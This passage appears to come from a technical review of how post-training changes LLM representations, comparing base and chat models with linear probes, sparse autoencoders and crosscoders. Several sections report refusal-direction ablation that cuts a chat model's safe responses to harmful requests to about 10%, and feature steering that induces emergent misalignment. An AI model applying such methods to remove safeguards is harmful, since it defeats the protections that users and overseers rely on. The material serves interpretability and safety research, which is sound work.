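Post-training can turn the direction that separates two classes of text. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the mean activation of one class to the mean of the other, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. For a probe with weights $w$, the separation is

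$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

If the spread within a class is the same in every direction, the best probe weights point along $\delta$. Rotating $\delta$ by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length then multiplies the old probe's $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. If $d'$ is 2.00 in the base model, a rotation of 30 degrees reduces it to $2.00 \times \cos 30° = 1.73$ in the chat model, and the AUC drops only from 0.92 to 0.89. A rotation of 60 degrees would reduce $d'$ to 1.00 and the AUC to 0.76.

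Real activations do not have equal spread in all directions, and the distance between the classes can also change. In each row of the next table, the class difference is rotated by 30 degrees, and the base model's own $d'$ is 2.00. The numbers are $d'$ values calculated from the formula.

| Change in the chat model | Base probe on chat model | Chat probe on chat model | Chat probe on base model |
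|---|---|---|---|
| The class difference turns and keeps its length | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| The class difference keeps its old component and gains a new one | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.73 |
| The same, but texts in both models vary three times as much along the new axis | 2.00 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

In the middle row, the chat model has added a second cue for telling the classes apart. The base probe doesn't use this cue and loses no accuracy on the chat model. Only the reverse transfer gets worse, because the chat model's probe relies partly on a cue that the base model doesn't have, which is why we test transfer in both directions. In the bottom row, the added component is so noisy that no good probe gives it much weight, so the 30-degree angle makes almost no difference in either direction. This can happen even after standardizing each coordinate, because the noisy axis can be a mixture of many correlated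 coordinates.

A small loss can therefore occur alongside a large angle for more than one reason, and we can't determine which applies by measuring the angle alone.

### Harmful requests in four model families

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe from safe requests, then applied each probe to two models derived from the same base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples produced with its larger model R1.

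The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. It pairs questions that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups that keep each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, rotating through all eight. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the training groups and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, without a chat template.

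| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe | Rotation in chat model | Base probe on distilled model | Rotation in distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.875 | 34.9° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.897 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.903 | 31.2° |
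| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.942 | 30.5° |

The probe columns contain AUCs. Across the eight transfers, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos describes the accuracy as similar but does not claim to have proved it equal. The uncertainty intervals include losses of up to about 0.045, and they are too narrow because any two test rounds share six of their seven training groups.

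The chat models did well mainly because their two classes were further apart. Converted to $d'$, the averages for Qwen2.5-14B are about 1.80 for the base model, 2.34 for the chat model's own probe, and 2.05 for the transferred probe. The transferred probe separated the classes less well than the chat model's own probe, but better than it had in the base model. This resembles the middle row of the previous table more than a pure rotation.

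In the distilled models, the transferred probe kept 88 to 98% of the $d'$ of the model's own probe, more than the 82 to 86% predicted by $\cos\theta$. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe's weights ignore, but calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four values. In the chat models, the share kept was above the cosine in two families and below it in the other two, with all differences within the margin of error. The cosine is therefore a reasonable approximation for chat models when the transferred probe is compared with the chat model's own probe rather than with the base model.

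To judge whether a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is large, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels that have nothing to do with safety. For 35 of them, the label was whether a prompt belonged to an arbitrary half of the eight prompt groups. For the other three, it was whether the prompt started with "How", had a capitalized word after the first, or was longer than the median. In three model families, distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than all 35 arbitrary-split directions, and in the fourth slightly less, by about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A similar angle for a partisan direction would therefore not be evidence that post-training had targeted partisanship. The controls cover only the distilled models, so there is no comparable benchmark for the chat models' smaller rotations.

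The opposite problem arises when training hardly changes the model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos included versions of all four base models that had gone through reinforcement learning alone, using one of several available for the fourth. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, and the probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these versions because transfer between near-identical models is bound to succeed.

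### Words, shuffled labels and new datasets

A probe may only detect keywords. This is a particular danger in transfer experiments because both models receive the same words. A keyword detector will probably transfer very well whether or not a more abstract representation survived.

To check whether the probes detected only vocabulary, Tsatsos trained a text-only baseline, using the same type of classifier on counts of words or short character sequences instead of activations. The best version reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, so they detected more than vocabulary on XSTest.

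That advantage shrank on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, which has 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so Llama's probe beat the classifier by only about 0.03. Moving the probes to the chat and distilled models still changed AUC by only −0.015 to +0.053. A probe can therefore transfer between models with almost no loss in accuracy even when it does little better than counting character sequences.

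The probes also responded to requests that only sounded harmful. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of these benign requests, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models. The AUC barely changed, so the increase looks like a shift in the scores, similar to the example in which every statement was classified as Democratic. Thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

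Another control is to shuffle the labels before training. The activations in these models have between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates, and XSTest has only 450 prompts. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit even random training labels perfectly, so training accuracy is uninformative. On held-out texts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5. If it does better, information has leaked from the training texts into the test texts. This would happen if rewordings of one survey question appeared in both sets and the shuffling gave them all the same random label.

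For political statements, the same precautions would mean pairing each statement with its reversal, so that both classes share most of their words, and testing the probe on topics left out of training. A probe trained on guns and immigration would have to recognize the stance of statements about abortion. Without these precautions, the probe could classify statements largely by terms such as "undocumented" and "illegal alien" instead of by their stance.

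### Truth carries over and refusal mostly does not

Du and colleagues built a truth probe from the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They took the activations at the last token of a prompt that gave four labeled examples and then the statement. For each of six sets of statements, they trained a probe on the other five.

A probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B classified statements about cities with 81.1% accuracy from the base model's activations. The same probe reached 95.9% on the chat model's activations, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. Across the six sets, the base probe's accuracy on the chat model ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probe. The differences were even smaller for a version of Llama trained with SFT only.

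Du and colleagues also steered the chat model with the base model's truth direction, which most transfer studies don't do. Adding the direction to the chat model's activations, or subtracting it, shifted the answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as the chat model's own direction did. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. So the transferred direction affects the chat model's answers, as well as being readable from its activations. But because the probe reads the last token, the direction could represent the truth of the statement, the answer the model is about to give, or some of each.

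The result for refusal was very different. In each model, Du and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at every layer and position, then kept the direction that influenced refusals most. The chat version of Llama refused all 100 harmless requests when they added its own direction to the activations, but 8% when they added the base model's direction. The version trained only with SFT refused 85% with the base model's direction, but it is not an earlier stage of Meta's chat model, so the gap cannot be attributed to the later stages of Meta's training. Removing the base model's direction from the activations for harmful requests changed almost nothing in either model.

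The transfer worked better from chat to base. Du and colleagues report that the chat model's refusal direction is effective in the base model. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, had found the same for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with weaker results for the first LLaMA model. It concludes that base models already have a capacity for refusal that chat training strengthens. For facts about the world, however, Du and colleagues found that patching worked better from base to chat, so how well a transfer works one way is a poor predictor of how well it works the other way.

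These findings seem to conflict with those of Tsatsos. For the same pair of Llama models, Tsatsos measured a rotation of 24 degrees between the models' directions from safe to unsafe requests, while Du and colleagues found very low cosine similarity between their directions from harmless to harmful ones. The prompts and scaling differed, but how each study selected its direction probably matters more. Tsatsos averaged over the end of the prompt and chose the direction that best separated the classes, which favors the recognition that a request is harmful. Du and colleagues searched for the layer and position with the most influence on refusal, which favors the process that turns this recognition into a refusal. Post-training could change that process while leaving the recognition mostly intact, which would be a change of readout.

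How much the process changes depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to fine-tune the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful requests: plain SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe before answering, and ORPO, a preference optimization method. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The plain SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma, the cosine between the plain SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 (angles of 37 and 44 degrees), although the two models had the same base and were trained on the same task.

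Differences in training data may account for part of ORPO's distance from the other two. Nguyen and colleagues describe the data as matched, but ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers and used a different selection of prompts. Sampling error may also contribute. When they recomputed the directions from resampled prompts, the cosines were mostly above 0.9, but even a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. Tsatsos corrected for this kind of error in the distilled models, and the correction changed the cosines by at most 0.03. Any study of an attitude that reports an angle should include such a check.

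If the training method alone can alter the refusal direction as much as Nguyen and colleagues found, a probe's successful transfer to Meta's chat model is weak evidence that it will work on another developer's model built on the same base. They did not move any probes between models, so their results don't show how much accuracy would have dropped.

### Estimates that chat models decline to give

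In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used the models' own answers as labels. They asked for numbers about four kinds of entity, choosing numbers that chat models often decline to provide.

| Entities | Number | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 222 | average IQ, corruption, attractiveness, life expectancy |
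| Occupations | 939 | average IQ, share of women, divorce rate, share who regularly lie at work |
| Political leaders | 2,282 | IQ, net worth, share of statements that are lies |
| Fictional people, by name only | 1,000 | IQ, income, age, alcohol consumption |

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B, each in a base and a chat version. The chat versions declined 63% of the questions on average, but the rate varied widely between attributes. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B never estimated the share of liars in an occupation, but it always gave an annual income.

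The base models answered directly. For each entity, Shrivastava and Holtzman also gave the base model the text "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, with no mention of the attribute, and recorded the activations at the last token. They fitted a linear regression to predict the base model's number from these activations. They then applied the regression to the chat model's activations for the same text and compared its predictions with the numbers they had obtained from the chat model despite its refusals.

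For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's numbers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. When probes were trained on the chat models, their predictions of a country's average IQ correlated above 0.8 with the answers in all three models. For occupations, their correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes in Gemma 2 9B and above 0.9 for some, and often around 0.6 in the two smaller models. The base model's probe transferred best for countries and, among the occupation attributes, for average IQ and the share of women. It did much worse in some cases, especially for political leaders and fictional people. Many of these failures were for attributes that the chat model's own probe could not predict well either.

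Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the representations behind some of the refused answers persist through post-training. This is plausible, and the pattern across entities supports it. The probes did poorly on fictional names, which work almost like a control because a model has learned a lot about countries but nothing about people who don't exist.

The correlations support only cautious conclusions. The probe that worked best in the base model might only measure a country's wealth, which would predict its life expectancy, its infant mortality and a prejudiced guess about its average IQ. There was no text-only baseline, and job titles alone can reveal a good deal about income or the share of women. The published correlations come from the layer that did best on the evaluation data, which inflates them slightly. Because the labels come from two different models, a poor result could mean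 that the representation has changed or only that the base and chat models give different numbers.

Of these experiments, this one is the most closely related to attitudes, because an estimate of how many people in an occupation lie is a judgment about a social group. But a model can repeat what people commonly say about lawyers in a survey-style answer and decline to endorse it in another, so we can't tell which position the chat model will state just because the estimate persists.

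### What success and failure allow researchers to conclude

If the probe still works on the chat model, a fixed linear classifier can read the label from that model's activations, but the model may not use the information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* puts this as "Decodability is not causality". With political statements, a model may also recognize a position without taking it.

Successful transfer doesn't rule out rewriting either. A probe trained on the base model reads only what that model represented, so it misses anything post-training added, as in the middle row of the table of rotations. Suppose a chat model still represented the politics of a statement as the base model did, but had also learned to mark one side's statements as extreme. A stance probe from the base model would transfer perfectly, yet the added mark could be the entire cause of the changed answers. Testing the chat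 model's probe on the base model would catch this, since that probe would use the mark and lose accuracy where the mark was missing. Tam's partisan direction comes from the chat model alone, so there is no base-model direction to compare it with.

Failure has several possible causes, and researchers can narrow them down with the measurements they already have.

| Change in the chat model | AUC of base probe | Accuracy of base probe at its old threshold | Chat model's own probe |
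|---|---|---|---|
| The class direction has rotated far | Falls | Falls | Works |
| All activations have shifted by the same vector | Stays the same | Can fall to chance | Works |
| The information is at another position or layer | Falls | Falls | Fails here, works elsewhere |
| The information is gone, or no longer linear | Falls | Falls | Fails everywhere |

Only the last row describes a loss of linearly readable information. If post-training rotates a direction in layer 12 and adjusts the layers above it to read the new direction, the probe fails even though the model does the same computation in different coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed wrote a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, which makes the probe insensitive to affine transformations, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the space. They found that simple transformations sometimes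 accounted for part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models, and that in those cases the representation had changed less than other methods indicated.

A transfer experiment on an attitude should report transfer from base to chat and from chat to base, with both AUC and accuracy, at several positions. If the stance probe transfers well, the next test is to steer both models with the base model's stance direction, scaling the steering by each model's own spread. A much weaker effect in the chat model would suggest a gate or new weights in the readout. If the effects are equal, something that the probe does not measure must have caused the changed attitude.

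## Reading both models with the same sparse autoencoder

A probe tests for one property that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many thousands of features and describes each activation using a few of them, so researchers can look for differences between the two models without specifying them first.

### Encoding and reconstructing an activation

From an activation $h$, the autoencoder computes a value for every feature, then uses these values to rebuild the activation:

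$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f\, d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The value $a_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is active. The decoder vector $d_f$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and the decoder vectors together form the dictionary. Training minimizes the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$.

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest, while a JumpReLU autoencoder removes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each feature. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 features and $k = 100$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder turns an activation of 4,096 numbers into a constant plus a weighted sum of 100 decoder vectors.

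Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts on which it is most active. No feature accounts for the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, $r = h - \hat{h}$.

### One dictionary, two dictionaries, or one trained further

The simplest way to compare the models is to apply one dictionary, usually the base model's, to both. Feature 16,410, for example, is then the same feature in both models, so its values can be compared directly. *From Weights to Features*, a 2026 paper on continual learning, uses a frozen dictionary as a "fixed coordinate system" in the same way. But the base model's dictionary may have no feature for a direction that only the chat model uses.

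Researchers can instead train a separate dictionary for each model and match the features by the similarity of their decoder vectors. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, give a formula for two sets of features $A$ and $B$, which they use within a single dictionary:

$$S(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} \max_{j \in B} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A value near 1 means every feature in $A$ has a close counterpart in $B$, but $B$ may still contain features with no counterpart in $A$. A search for features that only the chat model has should therefore use the chat model's dictionary as $A$. Training starts from random weights, so even two dictionaries for the same base model will not match perfectly. Researchers need the value for two such dictionaries as a baseline. Crosscoders, which learn features from both models jointly, avoid the matching step.

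The remaining option is to continue training the base model's dictionary on the chat model's activations. Each feature keeps its index, and the features whose decoder vectors rotate most are those whose representations may have changed. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this method, called stage-wise model diffing, to study how Llama 3.1 8B changed when developers trained it to process images. Extra training can rotate decoder vectors even if the model has not changed, so a control dictionary should get the same amount of extra training on the base model's activations.

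### Checking the fit

The comparison with a single dictionary starts with how well that dictionary reconstructs each model's activations. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

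Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the layer's activations set to zero.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran an early test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, using ordinary text rather than conversations. The table shows the results on the chat model. "Outliers" are the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly newlines and the marker that begins a text.

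| Dictionary | Outliers | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model's own | excluded | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Base model's | excluded | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Base model's | included | 98.38% | 32.2% | 170 |
| Base model's, trained further | included | 98.75% | 65.4% | 86 |

The transfer looks almost perfect by loss recovered but clearly worse by explained variance. Loss recovered is lenient because it compares the reconstruction with setting the whole layer to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.10 therefore lowers the score by only about one percentage point. Even the base dictionary's almost complete failure to reconstruct the outliers barely lowers it. Explained variance is the more useful check because a changed attitude may involve a small part of the activation that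 matters for few predictions.

Further training an existing dictionary took only 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training a new one. Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different.

Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the text. They tested six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families at three depths. When they switched from web text to chat logs, the variance that the autoencoder left unexplained in the base model rose by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The Qwen models showed very little deterioration, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data. Most of the deterioration came from the change in text, which is another reason to give both models the same plain statements.

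An average across layers can hide one where the dictionary fails. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and chat dictionaries for Dream-7B, a model that generates text by diffusion rather than from left to right. Both dictionaries worked about equally well on the chat model at five layers, but not at the deepest one. Testing the wrong layer is also an easy mistake. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base dictionary at first seemed to explain 82% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3 1.7B's chat version, but those activations came from a different layer than the one the dictionary was trained on. At the correct layer, it explained 50%.

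### Ranking features by activation shift

Once the fit is acceptable, researchers run both models on the same prompts and average each feature's activation over tokens and prompts. The activation shift is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f^{\,\text{chat}} - \bar{a}_f^{\,\text{base}}$$

They rank the features by $\Delta_f$, read examples of the texts that activate the top ones, and then test the most plausible ones causally.

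In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) carried out all of these steps, but they compared fine-tuned variants of chat models, not base and chat models. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Starting from four chat models, they trained one variant on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on sound advice in the same field. They ran both variants on 44 prompts and examined the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in each field.

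Both variants had learned to give advice in the same field, so changes caused by the field canceled out. Even so, most of the top features concerned the structure of conversations, particular tokens or the format of the prompt. A comparison of base and chat models has no such reference variant, so these features will probably make up even more of the top of the list. One remedy is to measure each feature's shift on non-political statements of the same form and subtract it from the shift on political ones.

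The average can also hide a change. If post-training makes a feature more active on Democratic statements and less active by the same amount on Republican ones, $\Delta_f$ is zero. Researchers can calculate the shift separately for each class, or average the absolute value of each change, as *From Weights to Features* does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also tracks the firing rate, the share of examples on which a feature is active. This helps distinguish a feature that is active more often from one that is only stronger when active.

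Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the top features and selected 25 to 39 per model, such as features for manipulation, sarcasm or requests to bypass a model's restrictions. They added each feature's decoder vector to the activations of the variant trained on sound advice. Of the 126 features, 25 made that variant give coherent misaligned answers. The strongest feature produced such answers in 62% of responses, while training on harmful advice produced them in at most 35%.

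The size of a feature's shift did not predict its effect. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. At their best settings, these features produced misaligned responses 0.06 to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected features. The ranking gave the researchers a useful shortlist, but they had to read the examples to find the features that caused misalignment.

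Adding a feature shows that it can produce a behavior, but not that its shift caused the behavior in the changed model. To show that, researchers have to undo the shift. When Vetter and colleagues subtracted one feature in the misaligned variants of Gemma 2 9B, misaligned answers fell to about 1%. But subtracting the features that had induced the most misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably remove it.

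The equivalent test for a political attitude would be to set a feature in the chat model back to its value in the base model on the same statement, then measure whether the chat model's lean returns to the base model's. Changing a random feature by the same amount would be a suitable control if that feature is active. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found in *Human Interventions as Labels* that their random features were inactive on the test prompts, so manipulating them changed nothing and was a weak control.

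### What a changed feature can mean

A feature's value can differ between the two models for three reasons.

| Change | Base dictionary on the chat model | Chat model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's direction has moved | Feature weaker or inactive on its usual inputs | A feature for the same inputs, with a decoder vector at an angle to the old one |
| The same direction is active on different inputs | Good reconstruction, different features active | A nearly identical decoder vector, different top examples |
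| The dictionary no longer fits | Poor reconstruction, unreliable feature values | Needed before any conclusion |

A feature is rewritten in the strict sense only if its direction moves, because the model then represents the same thing differently. If the direction is unchanged but active on different inputs, the chat model may be interpreting the text differently, or an earlier gate may have weakened the signal. A feature that weakens at the text positions under every wording is a borderline case. Its direction is unchanged, but the same sentence now produces a different state, which fits the broader definition of rewriting as a change in the encoder $E$.

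Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active on different inputs or at different strengths, which they call feature drift. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses the same term for directions that move during training. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and kept the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base dictionary's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed. But the active features differed considerably. The number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, about 18 to 67 would be shared.

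This supports feature drift, but a moved direction can produce the same pattern. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.8 and a value of 2.0 in the base model, and post-training rotates the direction by 30 degrees. The value falls to 1.73, as $d'$ did in the rotation example for probes, and the feature switches off because it is now below the threshold. A linear probe along the same direction would lose only 13% of its signal. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature whose value hasn't changed can drop out because others have become stronger. The overlap figures also lack a baseline showing how much features overlap between equally dissimilar activations within one model.

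The causal evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each model, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features in the base dictionary that responded most to harmful rather than harmless requests. The two lists shared only 5 features. They then combined each list's decoder vectors to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. When they removed the approximation based on the chat model's list, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the real refusal direction. Removing the approximation based on the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

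Directions already in the base dictionary are enough to control refusal in the chat model. But the best approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so about three quarters of that direction's squared length lies outside the 64 features. Only the chat model's prompts used the chat template, so the small overlap between the lists may partly reflect the difference in prompts.

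A model may still have its old features even when the dictionary no longer fits. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed a Gemma model through successive generations of retraining. Reconstruction got much worse with depth, but results on tests of individual features did not decline as strongly or consistently. Training the dictionary further removed much of the damage at a middle layer.

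### Poor fit where the answer forms

Dictionaries can fit badly at the answer position, the last token of the prompt. Zavattari and colleagues applied a dictionary trained on the base model to layer 21 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction error was 87% of the variance at the final formatting token of the chat template, compared with 34% on content tokens. They call this "indicative, not a measurement" because it comes from five prompts, three of them identical.

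The error was much lower, at 0.18, when measured relative to the overall size of the activations rather than to how much they vary between prompts. Zavattari and colleagues chose this measure because their prompts came in nearly identical pairs, which makes the variation artificially small. A set of political statements and their reversals could have the same problem. But an error that is small compared with the whole activation may still be larger than the difference between a statement and its reversal, so attitude studies should report both measures.

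A sparse autoencoder can fit poorly even on the model it was trained on. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) examined the last token of translation prompts in three base models. They measured fidelity as $1 - \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

| Base model | Fidelity at the last token |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.90 to 0.96 |
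| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.45 to 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 to 0.55 |

In Llama, the missing part was 45 to 74% as long as the activation itself.

Poor reconstruction weakens negative results more than positive ones. The dictionary for Qwen3 1.7B explained only half of the variance in the chat model, yet interventions on its features changed the outcome in all 30 test cases in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. An inactive feature is much harder to interpret. A probe with weights $w$ reads the sum of two parts:

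$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot r$$

In an invented example, Democratic statements score +2 on a partisan probe and Republican ones −2, but the autoencoder's reconstruction contributes only ±0.2 and the part it misses contributes ±1.8. The features would show almost no partisanship, although the model represents it clearly. Likewise, the inactive policy features in the study of partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B may not mean that the model lacks the information.

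Signals do get lost this way. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* used classifiers to detect from a model's activations whether a document had been in its fine-tuning data. They did worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and classifiers trained on what the reconstruction left out recovered much of the lost signal.

### What a short list of features can miss

Even a dictionary that fits well may spread a signal over too many features for a short list to capture. In Gemma 3 4B, where fidelity was above 0.9, Qian and Scherrer found a single direction that switched the model's output to English. Intervening with this direction or with the full activations produced English in 76 to 97% of outputs. At layer 15, the decoder vectors of the 50 best features accounted for only 48% of the direction's squared length, and those of the best 100 accounted for 54%. Intervening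 with selected features instead, even as many as 100, left the share of English outputs at its normal 0 to 5%.

The number of features needed depends on what is being predicted. In the study by Zavattari and colleagues, models had to decide whether to carry out a request or ask a question first. Ten features predicted this decision about as well as a probe of the full activation. But 50 features predicted whether the request was ambiguous with an AUC of only 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the probe.

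If partisanship is spread out in the same way, each feature's shift could be too small to rank near the top even though the combined change is large. Researchers can test this by running the stance probe on $h$, $\hat{h}$ and $r$ separately in both models. If the probe works on $h$ but not on $\hat{h}$, the dictionary has lost the signal. If it works on $\hat{h}$ but no small set of features predicts stance nearly as well, the signal is spread over many features, and the probe is the better tool for comparing the two models.

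## Crosscoders: one feature dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder learns one set of features from the base and chat models together, so researchers don't have to match two dictionaries or rely on one trained on a single model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

### One activation and two decoder vectors

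Both models process the same text, and for each token researchers record the residual stream of each model at one layer. The encoder combines the two vectors into a single list of feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,h^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{chat}}\,h^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

Feature $j$ therefore has one activation $f_j$ per token, which counts for both models. The decoder has a separate vector for each model and uses these vectors to rebuild the two states:

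$$\hat{h}^{m} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,m} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\,m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error in both models plus a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

This kind of penalty, called an L1 penalty, keeps most activations at zero. It multiplies each activation by the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the activations smaller and the vectors longer.

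Adding the two lengths makes it easier for the crosscoder to learn features that belong to only one model. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 1 and two vectors of length 1, a shared feature has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two separate features, one for each model. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined into one, the shared feature's penalty would be only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which would favor shared features over separate ones.

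### Relative decoder norm

If only the chat model needs a feature, the feature's decoder vector for the base model should shrink toward zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = 0.5\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

A value of 0 means the feature helps rebuild only the base model's states, and a value of 1 means it helps rebuild only the chat model's. At 0.5, the two vectors are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls features base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1.

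Some studies instead divide the length of the chat vector by the sum of both lengths. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If the base vector is half as long as the chat vector, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second 0.67, so thresholds from a study that uses one formula may not suit a study that uses the other.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and almost all the rest shared. Some of the base-only features represented conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, but most of the features specific to one model had no obvious meaning.

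If a feature's two decoder vectors are equally long but point in different directions, post-training has rewritten the feature in the strict sense. Almost all the shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet had closely aligned vectors, but for a few thousand, the correlation between the vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but did not investigate further.

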